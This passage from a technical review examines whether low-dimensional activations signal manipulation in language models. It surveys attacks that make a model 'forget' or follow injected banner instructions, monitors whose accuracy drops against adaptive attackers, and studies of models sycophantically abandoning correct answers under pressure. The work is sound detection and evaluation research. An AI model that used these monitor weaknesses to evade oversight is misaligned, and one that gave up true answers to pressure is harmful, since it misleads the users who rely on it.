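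The matrix A depends on the current token, so an attacker can choose text that makes the model forget. Bonetto's attack searched for prompts that shrink A's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. The radius fell from 0.98 to 0.32 on average, and accuracy on reasoning prompts fell from 72.3% to 19.8%. If the radius stayed at 0.98, the slowest-fading part of the state would keep about 82% of its size after ten tokens, compared with about 0.001% at 0.32.

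The sign changes when attackers know about the monitor. In a test with such attackers, the average spectral radius of one layer was 0.910 for adversarial prompts and 0.894 for benign ones. A classifier that combined measurements from all 24 layers still detected many attacks, but its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, fell from 0.96 to 0.84 against the strongest attacks.

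The spectral radius measures how quickly earlier input fades from a model's state, not how many directions its activations use. A 16-by-16 matrix that shrinks every direction to 0.32 of its size preserves all 16 equally and has a spectral radius of 0.32. The radius is higher, at 0.98, for a matrix that keeps 0.98 of one direction and erases the other 15. Transformers have no matrix that carries a running state from token to token, so Bonetto's result does not support the concentration premise for them.

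## Persuasion and sycophancy

Argument, assertion and social pressure can change a model's answer without any hidden instruction, trigger or edit to its activations. Persuasion here means giving a model text that moves it towards a different answer. It becomes manipulation when the text works through something other than evidence or reasons for that answer, such as flattery or insistence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to defer too readily to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim because the user seems to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false.

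### When a change of mind is legitimate

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions that separate a legitimate change of mind from a captured one. Pressure independence requires that the model's distribution of answers stay the same when pressure is added but the question and evidence don't change. Evidence responsiveness requires that the answers change when evidence for the opposite position replaces the original evidence, whatever the pressure. A model needs to meet both conditions, because one that ignored everything in its prompt except the question would meet the first and fail the second.

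The second condition requires only that the answers differ, not that they move by the right amount. In simple cases, Bayes' rule gives the right amount. If two answers are equally likely and a source is right 95% of the time on such questions, the source's word alone justifies 95% confidence. A user's belief can therefore count as evidence, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. Similarly, "an expert says so" can be evidence or pressure, depending on the expert. Mohsin and colleagues class assertions of authority as pressure, while Shapira and colleagues treat a claim from an expert or a textbook as better supported.

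Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time. Checking whether the answer is correct is not enough, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true.

### How often models give way

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five multimodal reasoning models on questions about images of clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and scenes that invite stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly, then added one of five kinds of pressure towards a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models adopted that answer.

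| Pressure | In the first prompt, average | In the first prompt, range across models | After the model had answered, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement of the wrong answer | 57.9% | 31–79% | 51.7% |
| Claimed authority | 45.1% | 18–65% | 34.8% |
| Social consensus | 39.8% | 15–69% | 41.3% |
| The user's belief | 30.2% | 12–44% | 32.6% |
| The user's strong conviction | 24.0% | 10–53% | 23.8% |

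The bare statement was the most effective on average, perhaps because it presents the wrong answer as a fact rather than as somebody's opinion. The models differed widely, however. When the pressure came after a first answer, Grok 4.2's overall rate fell from 37% to 11%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40% to 51%.

Studies disagree about how much authority sways language models. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that users' claims about their own expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in seven older models of up to about 8 billion parameters. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of abandoning correct answers rose from 38% to 84% when they attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor instead of the user. When the model reasoned first, the rates were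 8% and 21%. The results are compatible if users' descriptions of themselves have little effect on models and a separate source has a large effect.

Shapira and colleagues' results for newer models fit this pattern. They also show that a low sycophancy score can mislead, because Claude Opus 5 scored low but was reluctant to revise its answers at all. It adopted an answer suggested by the user in 21% of cases and one from a source described as trustworthy in 27%, although in half of these questions the source's suggestion would have corrected a mistake. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%, so Sonnet distinguished more between the user and the better source (20 points) than Opus did (6 points).

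The deference does not seem to be an attempt to please the user. Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the user's false claim had about the same effect as before. In each of two smaller models, they then set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers instead selected weights using examples of reliable sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only some of the weights they depend on. An internal sign of sycophancy might therefore also appear whenever a model accepts a useful correction.

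Models sometimes defer because they don't know the answer. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, challenged models' answers without naming an alternative. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a correct answer in 23% of trials and a wrong one in 41%. Pokharel and Agrawal call abandoning a wrong answer "uninformed deference", but the challenge was justified in those trials, and some of the changes may have been corrections. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty from sycophancy by asking each question repeatedly and computing the entropy of the answers before applying any pressure. High entropy means the model was unsure from the start.

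### Inside a persuaded model

No published study appears to measure the effective rank, participation ratio or intrinsic dimension of a model's activations before and after someone persuades it. The closest work tracks which answer the activations favour.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct answer and the user's wrong answer through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The two had similar scores in the first ten layers, and the user's answer became dominant at around layer 19. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the correct answer never gained the lead it had without that opinion. If that is right, a monitor designed to detect the weakening of a strong competing answer would miss the change, because the correct answer never became strong. The decoded predictions with and without the opinion diverged sharply a few layers later, but this measures how much the two distributions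 differ, not how broad either one is.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the activation at layer 32 with one from a prompt without the opinion, which reduced sycophancy. Layer 32 is the model's last, so the replacement acts almost directly on the output and gives little evidence of where the change begins.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a more specific mechanism for four-option questions. In a Llama 3 model, one attention head in layer 17 copies whichever option it attends to, and persuasive text redirects its attention. On prompts where persuasion had succeeded, replacing the head's output with its output from a neutral prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 points on average. Replacing only the head's attention pattern raised it by 42 points, so most of the effect comes from where the head attends.

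After this head, the activations for the four options lie near the corners of a tetrahedron, and three directions account for 84.5% of the variance. Persuasion is not the cause of this low dimension, because four cluster means can span at most three dimensions, as in neural collapse, and the tetrahedron also appears with neutral prompts. The diversity of the activations depends on how often each answer occurs. If all activations sat exactly at the corners and the four answers were equally common, the participation ratio would be 3. Persuasion that swapped answers but kept them equally common would leave it at 3. If an attacker raised one option to 70% of the answers and left the others at 10% each, the ratio would fall to 2.34, although the model would be no more decided on any single question.

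Sun, Kong and colleagues describe successful persuasion as a sharp jump between corners rather than a gradual rise in uncertainty. However, they compare only one neutral and one persuasive version of each question, so they cannot tell whether a weaker appeal would have left the model between two answers.

Activations can also switch between the factual and non-factual sides of a direction without any change in diversity. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a model claims to be conscious. For questions on that topic, the factual and non-factual answers swapped sides, while answers about general science mostly stayed where they were. In a scripted argument between two copies of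 a model, the answers swapped back and forth with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play, not as a change in the model's knowledge. An exact swap mirrors the activations and leaves the variance in every direction the same, so no measure of diversity would detect it.

Another difficulty is that measuring at the last token of the prompt may be too early for reasoning models. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), classifiers that read activations at the end of the prompt predicted sycophancy with only 55% to 68% accuracy, and accuracy rose by 8 to 18 points while the models reasoned. When Islam and colleagues gave models back the reasoning they had produced without pressure, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on mathematical figures became correct again.

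*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) showed that classifiers applied to a small Llama model's activations can track persuasion through a whole conversation. The model was reading dialogues between other speakers, so its activations show that it recognised persuasion, not that it was persuaded.

The direction of an activation may be more informative than its diversity. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), genuine and sycophantic agreement had similar representations in early layers but almost perpendicular ones by layer 25 (cosine similarity of about 0.07). A steering vector can still affect both kinds of agreement. The one in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) overlapped almost equally with each, which is possible because a direction halfway between two perpendicular directions overlaps equally with both.

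### Prompts as evidence and steering vectors as priors

Bigelow and colleagues' equation from the first section is Bayes' rule written in log odds:

log odds after the prompt = log odds before the prompt + weight of the evidence

The first term on the right is a·m + b, which includes the effect of steering, and the second is γN^(1−α), from the N examples in the prompt. Setting the sum to zero gives the number of examples at which the model becomes as likely to show a behaviour as not:

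N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose the starting log odds b are −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 4. In Bigelow and colleagues' tests, the predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

Sixteen examples without steering and four with it both give final log odds of exactly zero. A monitor that measures only the resulting confidence therefore cannot distinguish the effect of evidence from that of an altered prior.

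"Evidence" also has a narrow meaning here. The examples are questions answered as, say, a psychopath would answer them, so they are good evidence about which persona the model should adopt but not about whether the answers are true. A model could therefore update its beliefs about its role exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes and still assert falsehoods, which fits Lampinen and colleagues' interpretation.

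The equation describes averages over many prompts and a choice between only two concepts. The steering vectors had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging whether an update is justified, and do not assume that models update in a Bayesian way.

### A proof and a falsehood

Suppose a model gives equal probability to two answers when somebody asks whether 3,599 is prime. One user writes that 59 × 61 = 3,599, which proves that it is not. Another writes, with great confidence and no argument, that it is prime. Each message moves the model to 95% confidence in the answer it supports. The entropy of the two answers is

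before: −2 × 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats

after: −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It falls by the same amount in both cases because it depends on how the probability is divided, not on which answer has the larger share or why. The proof justifies at least 95% confidence. If the second user is right about such questions 60% of the time, their assertion justifies only 60% confidence, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. The error is the gap between 60% and 95%, and detecting it requires knowing how reliable the user is, which can't be determined from the entropy.

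Sycophancy experiments often start from a different point, a question that the model already answers correctly. The table adds two such cases.

| What the user supplies | Probability of "not prime" | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, to an undecided model | 50% → 95% | 0.69 → 0.20 |
| False assertion, to an undecided model | 50% → 5% | 0.69 → 0.20 |
| False assertion that creates doubt | 95% → 50% | 0.20 → 0.69 |
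| False assertion that reverses the answer | 95% → 5% | 0.20 → 0.20 |

Manipulation can therefore lower the entropy, raise it or leave it the same. A monitor that compared entropy only at the start and the end would miss a complete reversal, which is the worst outcome for a model that could have answered correctly.

The same problem could affect the activations. If the two answers lie at opposite ends of one direction, the proof and the falsehood move the activation equally far in opposite directions. Any difference in diversity might come from the messages themselves, since a proof usually contains more varied text than an assertion.

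### Testing with later counter-evidence

One reply is that a model which had weighed the evidence would later respond to new evidence, whereas a captured one would not.

The Bayesian account gives no reason to expect two equally confident models to respond differently to opposing evidence. At 95%, both models have log odds of 2.94 in favour of their answer, and evidence that lowers the log odds by 2.94 would return either of them to 50%. The models would differ only if manipulation had also changed how they update, and a researcher would have to show that separately.

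The right response to a challenge also depends on which answer the model holds. Someone can correct the falsehood by supplying the factors, and the model should then change its answer. There is no sound evidence against the proof, so a model that understood it should hardly change its position, and might look more rigid than a model that gave up the falsehood. A fair test should include a sound correction and an unsupported challenge of similar length and tone, and measure how much more the model responds to the correction.

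Mohsin and colleagues built a dataset with a similar contrast, in which pressure favours one position and the evidence sometimes favours the other. They trained models with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for following evidence. On factual questions, the shift in DeepSeek-R1's answers under pressure fell from 0.014 to 0.010, while the difference between its answers to opposing evidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46 (both on a scale from 0 to 1). They scored the answers with a separate model that detects contradictions between texts, so the scores do not measure whether the answers were correct. Shapira and colleagues tried simpler remedies, such as instructions not to defer to the user, but these also made models less responsive to good sources.

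Responsiveness, like effective rank, needs to be compared with a baseline from the same model. Even when nobody was manipulating it, Opus 5 often kept its answer after a trustworthy source disagreed.

Researchers could also remove parts of the original message. In a case study with Qwen2.5-7B, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that the middle and final layers gave far more attention to an argument's conclusion than to its reasons. Masking the conclusion's key words while keeping the reasons undid the persuasion. If a model had understood the factors of 3,599, it should still answer "not prime" after researchers delete that conclusion. Deleting the claim from the bare assertion leaves nothing to persuade the model. This test separates the two cases without waiting for counter-evidence, but it relies on the model's answers rather than a measure of diversity.

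## Whether low dimension means less deliberation

If fewer directions mean less deliberation, the link should hold even when nobody is manipulating the model. Several groups have measured dimension while language models solve mathematics problems or answer general questions, and their results give little support for this link. The results are also easy to misread, because the papers use "dimension" for several different quantities.

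### The case for the premise

The simplest way to get information out of an activation is a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold. If each activation is a point, a linear readout can divide a set of points into two groups in more ways when the points spread over more dimensions. There are about 16.8 million (2²⁴) ways to assign yes or no to 24 situations, each represented by one point. A linear readout can produce only 48 of these patterns if the points lie on a line, 4,096 if they spread over three dimensions without any special alignment, and all of them if they spread over 23.

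Recordings from monkeys suggested that this capacity matters for behaviour. Two monkeys saw two objects in succession and had to remember both the objects and their order. The possible objects and two kinds of memory test gave 24 situations. Researchers recorded 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in working memory, and estimated dimension by counting the groupings of situations that a linear classifier could learn. Only one test, with 12 situations, produced enough mistakes to compare. In that test, the dimension was close to its maximum on correct trials and much lower on wrong ones. On wrong trials, a classifier could still identify the objects the monkey had seen, but the neurons showed weaker non-linear mixed selectivity, meaning responses to a combination that differ from the sum of the responses to its parts.

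The researchers measured dimension across 12 situations and many trials, much as a prompt cloud combines many prompts. The result therefore shows how distinct the situations were in the brain, not how many options a monkey weighed on one trial. It still seems to fit the premise that low dimension means less deliberation, since the animals had the facts but combined them less well. However, inconsistent responses could also have lowered the measured dimension, because a classifier learns fewer groupings from noisy data.

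*Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex* adds a reason why many dimensions might be useful to a brain. When monkeys learned the values of new pairs of objects, each pair used different dimensions, which reduced interference with what they had learned before. This finding is again about many tasks over a session, not the alternatives within one decision.

### Replies from neuroscience

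Later studies of errors disagree. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained monkeys to judge whether two stimuli appeared in the same place, and found no appreciable difference in non-linear mixed selectivity between correct and wrong trials. This is a weak counterexample because fewer than 9% of the prefrontal neurons had this selectivity, and they tested single neurons instead of the dimension of the whole population.

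Two studies of mice had different results. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, cells in one cortical area carried 86% less information about the crucial combination of two cues when the mice made errors. In *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning*, dimension hardly changed when trained mice made mistakes, but the directions in use carried less information about the task. Activity can therefore become less useful with little change in its dimension.

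The most serious challenge is an experiment in which dimension fell as animals learned. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned which combinations of colour and shape predicted a reward. Blue squares and green diamonds predicted a reward, while blue diamonds and green squares did not. Early in training, linear classifiers could read out the colour, the shape and the combination. With learning, colour and shape became harder to read out while the combination stayed equally readable, and the top direction's share of the variance rose from 47% to 58%. When the researchers introduced new colours that followed the same rule, the animals told rewarded from unrewarded trials sooner than they had the first time, and their neurons gradually came to represent the old and new colours in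 the same way.

In this experiment, low dimension went with knowing which information mattered. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training differences explain the conflict with the earlier result. Their animals faced the whole task from the first session. Other experiments teach tasks in parts or change which information is relevant, and this may lead the brain to keep more information readable. Brain scans of people fit this explanation. *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* reports that the frontal cortex kept less detail about a stimulus, and more about its category, when participants had only one categorisation rule to follow.

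### Dimension falls while models reason

Language models also compress their activations while they reason. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They recorded the last token's activation at every step as each model answered questions from a general-knowledge test. This gave one cloud of points per answer and layer. The clouds' intrinsic dimension, estimated from each point's 20 nearest neighbours, fell with depth and often ended below ten.

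A lower dimension did not consistently go with better reasoning. Some of the more compressed models scored about the same as less compressed ones on benchmarks, or worse. Ma and colleagues therefore added a quantity meant to distinguish useful compression from a loss of information. They call it information volume:

V = ½ ln det(I + (d/T) ZZᵀ) = ½ Σ ln(1 + dλᵢ)

Z holds the centred activations of one answer, d is the number of coordinates, T is the number of tokens and λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Every direction adds to the sum, and those with more variance add more. A trajectory that hardly moves from one point has a volume near zero. In all the models, volume rose with depth while dimension fell. The researchers take this as evidence that deeper layers suppress noise and amplify what matters for the task.

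But volume also depends on the length of the vectors. Suppose the activations have 1,000 coordinates and a variance of 1 along each of ten directions. Their volume is 5 × ln 1,001, or 34.5. Doubling the length of every vector raises each variance to 4 and the volume to 41.5, with no change in shape and no new information. Activation vectors tend to grow in later layers, and the method does not scale them to a common length. The rise in volume with depth could therefore come partly or entirely from this growth.

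A score that combines volume, the dimension of the answers and the dimension of the vocabulary vectors had rank correlations above 0.9 with benchmark results. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, and model size might account for much of this correlation. The formula for volume contains the number of coordinates, so wider models score higher. The dimension of the vocabulary vectors is also close to a model's width, and larger models usually do better on benchmarks. Ma and colleagues also report that the compact structure did not reappear when they shuffled the order of the tokens in each trajectory. This is puzzling because neither measure uses the order of the points, so shuffling recorded activations cannot change the result.

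In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a reason why compression might help. They pooled activations from ten answers to school mathematics problems and found that the dimension dipped in the middle layers. In a separate test, they gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern in different words. Classifiers trained to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary worked best on the other in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. The middle layers therefore had fewer dimensions and also held more abstract information.

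Removing certain attention heads, most of them in the middle layers, also hurt accuracy more than removing heads at random. But the researchers chose those heads by how the sizes of their outputs varied together over time, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of dimension. Abstract information can accompany either a peak or a dip in dimension, depending on the cloud and the kind of information. In the prompt clouds of Cheng and colleagues, grammar and meaning were most readable around the layers where dimension peaked.

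### Harder problems give broader trajectories

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz et al., 2026) compared 43 easy and 43 hard mathematics problems. Three Qwen2.5 models wrote three solutions to each problem. For each solution, the researchers counted the principal directions needed to cover 95% of the variance in the activations three quarters of the way through the network.

| Model | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Directions, easy | Directions, hard |
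|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 64% | 12% | 133 | 186 |
| 1.5B | 85% | 17% | 127 | 206 |
| 7B | 96% | 48% | 155 | 285 |

Harder problems gave broader trajectories in all three models. The counts separated easy from hard problems with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96. If hard problems require more deliberation, this is the best evidence from language models that low dimension means less deliberation.

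Length could explain some or all of the effect, because more tokens allow more directions and hard problems tend to need longer solutions. More solutions to hard problems were cut off at the 1,200-token limit, but the gap in dimension remained when Masoomi and colleagues excluded all cut-off solutions. They could also predict difficulty from the first fifth of each solution, but that fifth contains more tokens when the solution is longer. They did not repeat their comparison of dimension with equal numbers of tokens, though they did so for their prediction of correctness. The participation ratio rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 on hard problems.

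Masoomi and colleagues do not report whether correct solutions had a higher or lower dimension than wrong ones. In the 7B model, 67 of the 72 wrong solutions were to hard problems, so the wrong ones probably had the higher dimension on average, the opposite of the result in monkeys. But this difference would be little evidence about deliberation, because it could come entirely from difficulty. A more useful comparison would be between correct and wrong solutions of equal length to the same problem.

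To predict whether a solution would be correct, they used seven other features, such as the average position of the activations and how far the activations moved from token to token. Difficulty complicates this result as well. One can calculate from the accuracies in the table how well a detector would do if its only input were whether a problem was easy or hard.

| Model | First fifth of the solution | Whole solution | Difficulty alone |
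|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The seven features add something in the smallest and largest models, but almost nothing in the middle one.

### Other meanings of intrinsic dimension

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use "intrinsic dimension" to mean the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model can learn a task to a given accuracy. This does not measure the spread of activations. They fine-tuned two Gemma models on the same mathematics problems with 14 styles of solution, from bare answers to programs that an interpreter runs.

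The researchers varied the number of trainable parameters with low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-1 pair has 2,000 weights to train instead of a million. The researchers tried 20 to 30 sizes for each style and recorded the smallest that reached a shared accuracy threshold on the training problems.

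Solution styles that needed fewer parameters gave better results on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 in the smaller model. In the larger model, solutions written as programs needed 1.5 million parameters and reached an overall accuracy of 46%, while bare answers needed 5.2 billion and reached 7%. When the researchers replaced half of a set of short solutions with wrong ones, the number of parameters needed rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion.

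A low value therefore means that a style of solution is easy to learn. The activations of the trained model may still vary in as many directions as before. A low value also does not always go with more reasoning. On a group of puzzles about rotating cubes, continuing number sequences and counting rectangles, answers without reasoning needed the fewest parameters and gave the best results.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) uses the term for a different quantity, the number of principal directions that cover 80% of the variance in a model's logits. This number stayed roughly constant as Qwen3-32B read further into worked solutions. The table compares the five uses.

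| Study | What the number counts | What it describes | What a lower value went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Local coordinates | Activations in one answer | Deeper layers, but not consistently better reasoning |
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | Local coordinates | Activations pooled from ten answers | Middle layers, where patterns transferred best |
| Masoomi and colleagues | Directions for 95% of the variance | Activations in one solution | Easier problems |
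| Nadgir and colleagues | Directions for 80% of the variance | Logits | No clear trend along the text |
| Prasad and colleagues | Trainable parameters | A model and its training set | Better results after training |

### Measures that do not count directions

Other measures, such as the layer at which a prediction settles, follow the model's answer more directly. If settling later meant more deliberation, the layer should vary with the question. In the Qwen model that Aravindan and Kejriwal studied, however, it was the same for all four sets of questions. This suggests that the layer depends largely on the model, although results for whole sets could hide differences between individual questions.

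Another is how often the model changes its preferred answer. Such changes can lower the measured diversity. Suppose a model's activations have a variance of 0.1 in each of 50 directions, which gives a participation ratio of 50. The model then starts to switch between two answers at opposite ends of another direction, which adds a variance of 1 there. The variances now sum to 6 and their squares sum to 1.5, so the participation ratio falls to 36 / 1.5, or 24. A monitor would therefore report less diversity when the model began to weigh a second answer.

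Chain-of-Embedding measures how far an activation moves, and how sharply it turns, from one layer to the next. Masoomi and colleagues tested two versions as predictors of correctness in the 7B model. Both were near chance a fifth of the way through the solution (0.53 and 0.56) and better at the end (0.75 and 0.76). Next-token entropy scored 0.44 and 0.62 at the same points. Predicting correctness is different from measuring deliberation, because a model can weigh a problem carefully and still get it wrong.

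Predictive entropy has a further problem, because reasoning may break one large choice into many small ones. Nadgir and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a choice between m options that is proportional to m^(2/d), where d is the dimension of the input. The errors of successive steps add up. With 1,024 possible answers and d = 3, the bound is proportional to 1,024^(2/3), or about 102, for a single choice and to 10 × 2^(2/3), or about 16, for ten choices between two options. With d = 14, the single choice has the lower bound (2.7 compared with 11), so in this theory a higher dimension can make step-by-step reasoning less useful.

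Choosing directly among 1,024 equally likely answers starts from an entropy of 6.9 nats. Ten two-way choices can rule out just as many answers, but each has an entropy of only 0.69 nats. Qwen3-32B's predictions are consistent with this. Its entropy was about ten times lower on worked mathematics solutions than on Wikipedia text, but about as high as on Wikipedia when it had to give the answer at once. The test shows that low entropy at each step is compatible with a careful solution, but it does not measure how certain the model is during its own reasoning, because people wrote the solutions.

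### A solved sum, a slogan and a muddle

Suppose three models are asked to compute 17 × 24. The first adds 340 and 68, gets 408, and then repeats "the answer is 408" a few times. An attacker has made the second repeat a four-word slogan. The third loses track and jumps between 398, 418, a conversion into inches and a remark about prime numbers.

If each word of the slogan had the same activation every time, the repetitions would give four distinct points, which span at most three directions. The same is true of "the answer is 408". The confused model's activations might span fifty directions. By this measure, the confused model would seem to be deliberating most, and the other two would look alike.

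Both halves of this contrast have parallels in the brain. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal activity first represented the numbers and their order in detail. It then became low-dimensional and represented the decision in the same way whatever the numbers were, so the dimension fell at the end of the processing. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that when signals from the cerebellum were disrupted, the dimension of activity in the cortex rose and linear readouts became worse at generalising to new conditions.

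Changing the question is a better way to tell the three models apart. If 24 becomes 25, the solver's answer should change to 425 and the slogan should stay the same. The confused model's text will probably change too, but it will reach 425 only by luck. The models differ in how their answers depend on the evidence, as in the example of the proof and the falsehood about 3,599.

### What survives of the premise

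Low dimension means less deliberation only in a weak sense. When activations occupy few directions, a linear readout can make fewer groupings, so an extreme collapse could make a model lose distinctions it needs. But a model can keep many alternatives apart in very few directions. For example, if the loop that Wurgaft and colleagues found for the seven days of the week were a flat circle, a linear readout could pick out any single day from two dimensions. However, it could separate only 44 of the 128 possible sets of days from the rest, so it might not be able to pick out an arbitrary group such as Monday, Thursday and Saturday.

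An ordinary decision between a few options therefore needs far fewer directions than models normally use. If intrinsic dimension fell from 10 to 8, there would still be more than enough dimensions to represent every option in a multiple-choice question, or both the user's request and an attacker's instruction.

Dimension may track how much work a model does on a problem. The broader trajectories on hard problems would support this if they also appeared in passages of equal length. Even then, a narrow trajectory could mean that the problem was easy, that the model had already solved it, or that the model had never considered it.

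## Diversity against simpler detectors, and how to test it

Besides measuring the diversity of a model's activations, a monitor can check where an activation lies or which part of the prompt the attention heads read from. The specificity premise is therefore useful only if a fall in diversity provides information that these simpler signals do not.

In principle, a diversity measure could detect changes that a classifier using only the mean activation would miss. Suppose the tokens of one prompt lie at +1 and −1 along each of 50 directions, while the tokens of another prompt all lie on one line, evenly on both sides of the origin. Both clouds have a mean of zero, so the classifier cannot tell them apart, although the participation ratio is 50 for one and 1 for the other. Activation steering can instead move the mean without changing the diversity around it. Experiments are needed to show which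 of these changes attacks cause, and very few studies have compared the two kinds of signal on the same inputs.

### Direct comparisons

The closest comparison comes from Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text, and put a banner with a malicious instruction on one screenshot per task. One of their detectors used a single number per layer, computed over the image tokens:

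collapse ratio = length of the mean activation ÷ length of the deviations from the mean

The ratio is high when all the tokens have nearly the same activation. At the best layer, the ratio reached an area under the ROC curve (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.634. A linear classifier that read the activations themselves reached 0.998.

This is a poor result for collapse, but the ratio would be the same whether the deviations lay along one direction or a hundred, so effective rank might do better or worse. The score also doesn't show whether the attack raised or lowered the ratio.

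The 0.998 also overstates how well the classifier detects malicious text. Li, Fan and Zhuang replaced that text with scrambled letters in the same place, font and colour. The classifier still separated these harmless banners from clean screenshots with a score of 0.998, but it ranked malicious banners above scrambled ones no better than chance (0.489). It was somewhat better at ranking malicious banners above banners with ordinary commands (0.718). When they hid instructions in the page's text or in a tool's output instead, the scores against clean steps were only 0.705 and 0.771. Classifiers trained on these text injections tended to rank harmless text of about the same length above the malicious text. A diversity measure would need to pass the same controls.

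*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested a diversity measure, EigenScore, on the related problem of detecting false answers. EigenScore is the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance of activations from ten sampled continuations of a question, and is similar to the information volume of Ma and colleagues. Its AUROC was between 0.433 and 0.529 across three models and four datasets, while linear classifiers scored between 0.904 and 1.000.

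However, EigenScore could hardly have scored well in this test. Each question came with a true and a false answer from the dataset. The linear classifier used the activations for that answer, but EigenScore used continuations sampled from the question alone, so the true and false versions got practically the same score. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch. Attention entropy, which the study computed on the supplied answer, scored between 0.866 and 0.941 on questions that came with a passage of evidence, and between 0.489 and 0.774 on the other datasets.

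### Classifiers that read position

A linear classifier measures an activation's position along one direction. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* trained such classifiers on single layers of Qwen3-4B and tested them against 100 harmless questions that deliberately used the vocabulary of attacks. At layer 24, the AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a separate text classifier. Part of the gap is probably because the researchers trained their own classifiers on the kind of attack in the test but used the text classifier as released.

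Layers 1 and 36 scored almost the same (0.888 and 0.892), but the choice of layer mattered when attackers replaced letters with similar-looking digits. The layer 1 classifier caught only 13.3% of these attacks, while the layer 24 classifier caught them all. Layer 24 is also where replacing the activation changed the model's compliance most reliably. Replacements up to layer 18 had little effect, even though a classifier could detect an attack from layer 1. These replacement results give a researcher a reason to choose a layer before looking at detection scores. Replacing one token's activation had a much weaker effect in reasoning models and in agents that take several steps. These monitors also become less reliable against an adversary who knows how they work.

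Like the proposed diversity monitor, some position-based detectors need no examples of attacks. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a detector that uses only clean prompts to learn how a model's predictions normally develop from layer to layer, then flags outliers. With trained versions of the logit lens, it reached an average AUROC of at least 0.99 on five classification tasks, but it was weak on general-knowledge and logic questions.

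Classifiers trained on attacks often learn to recognise the dataset as well. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets, some entirely malicious and others entirely benign. A classifier can therefore label the contents of an email archive as harmless just by recognising the archive's format. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each test dataset from training. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four main models, and standard corrections did not remove it.

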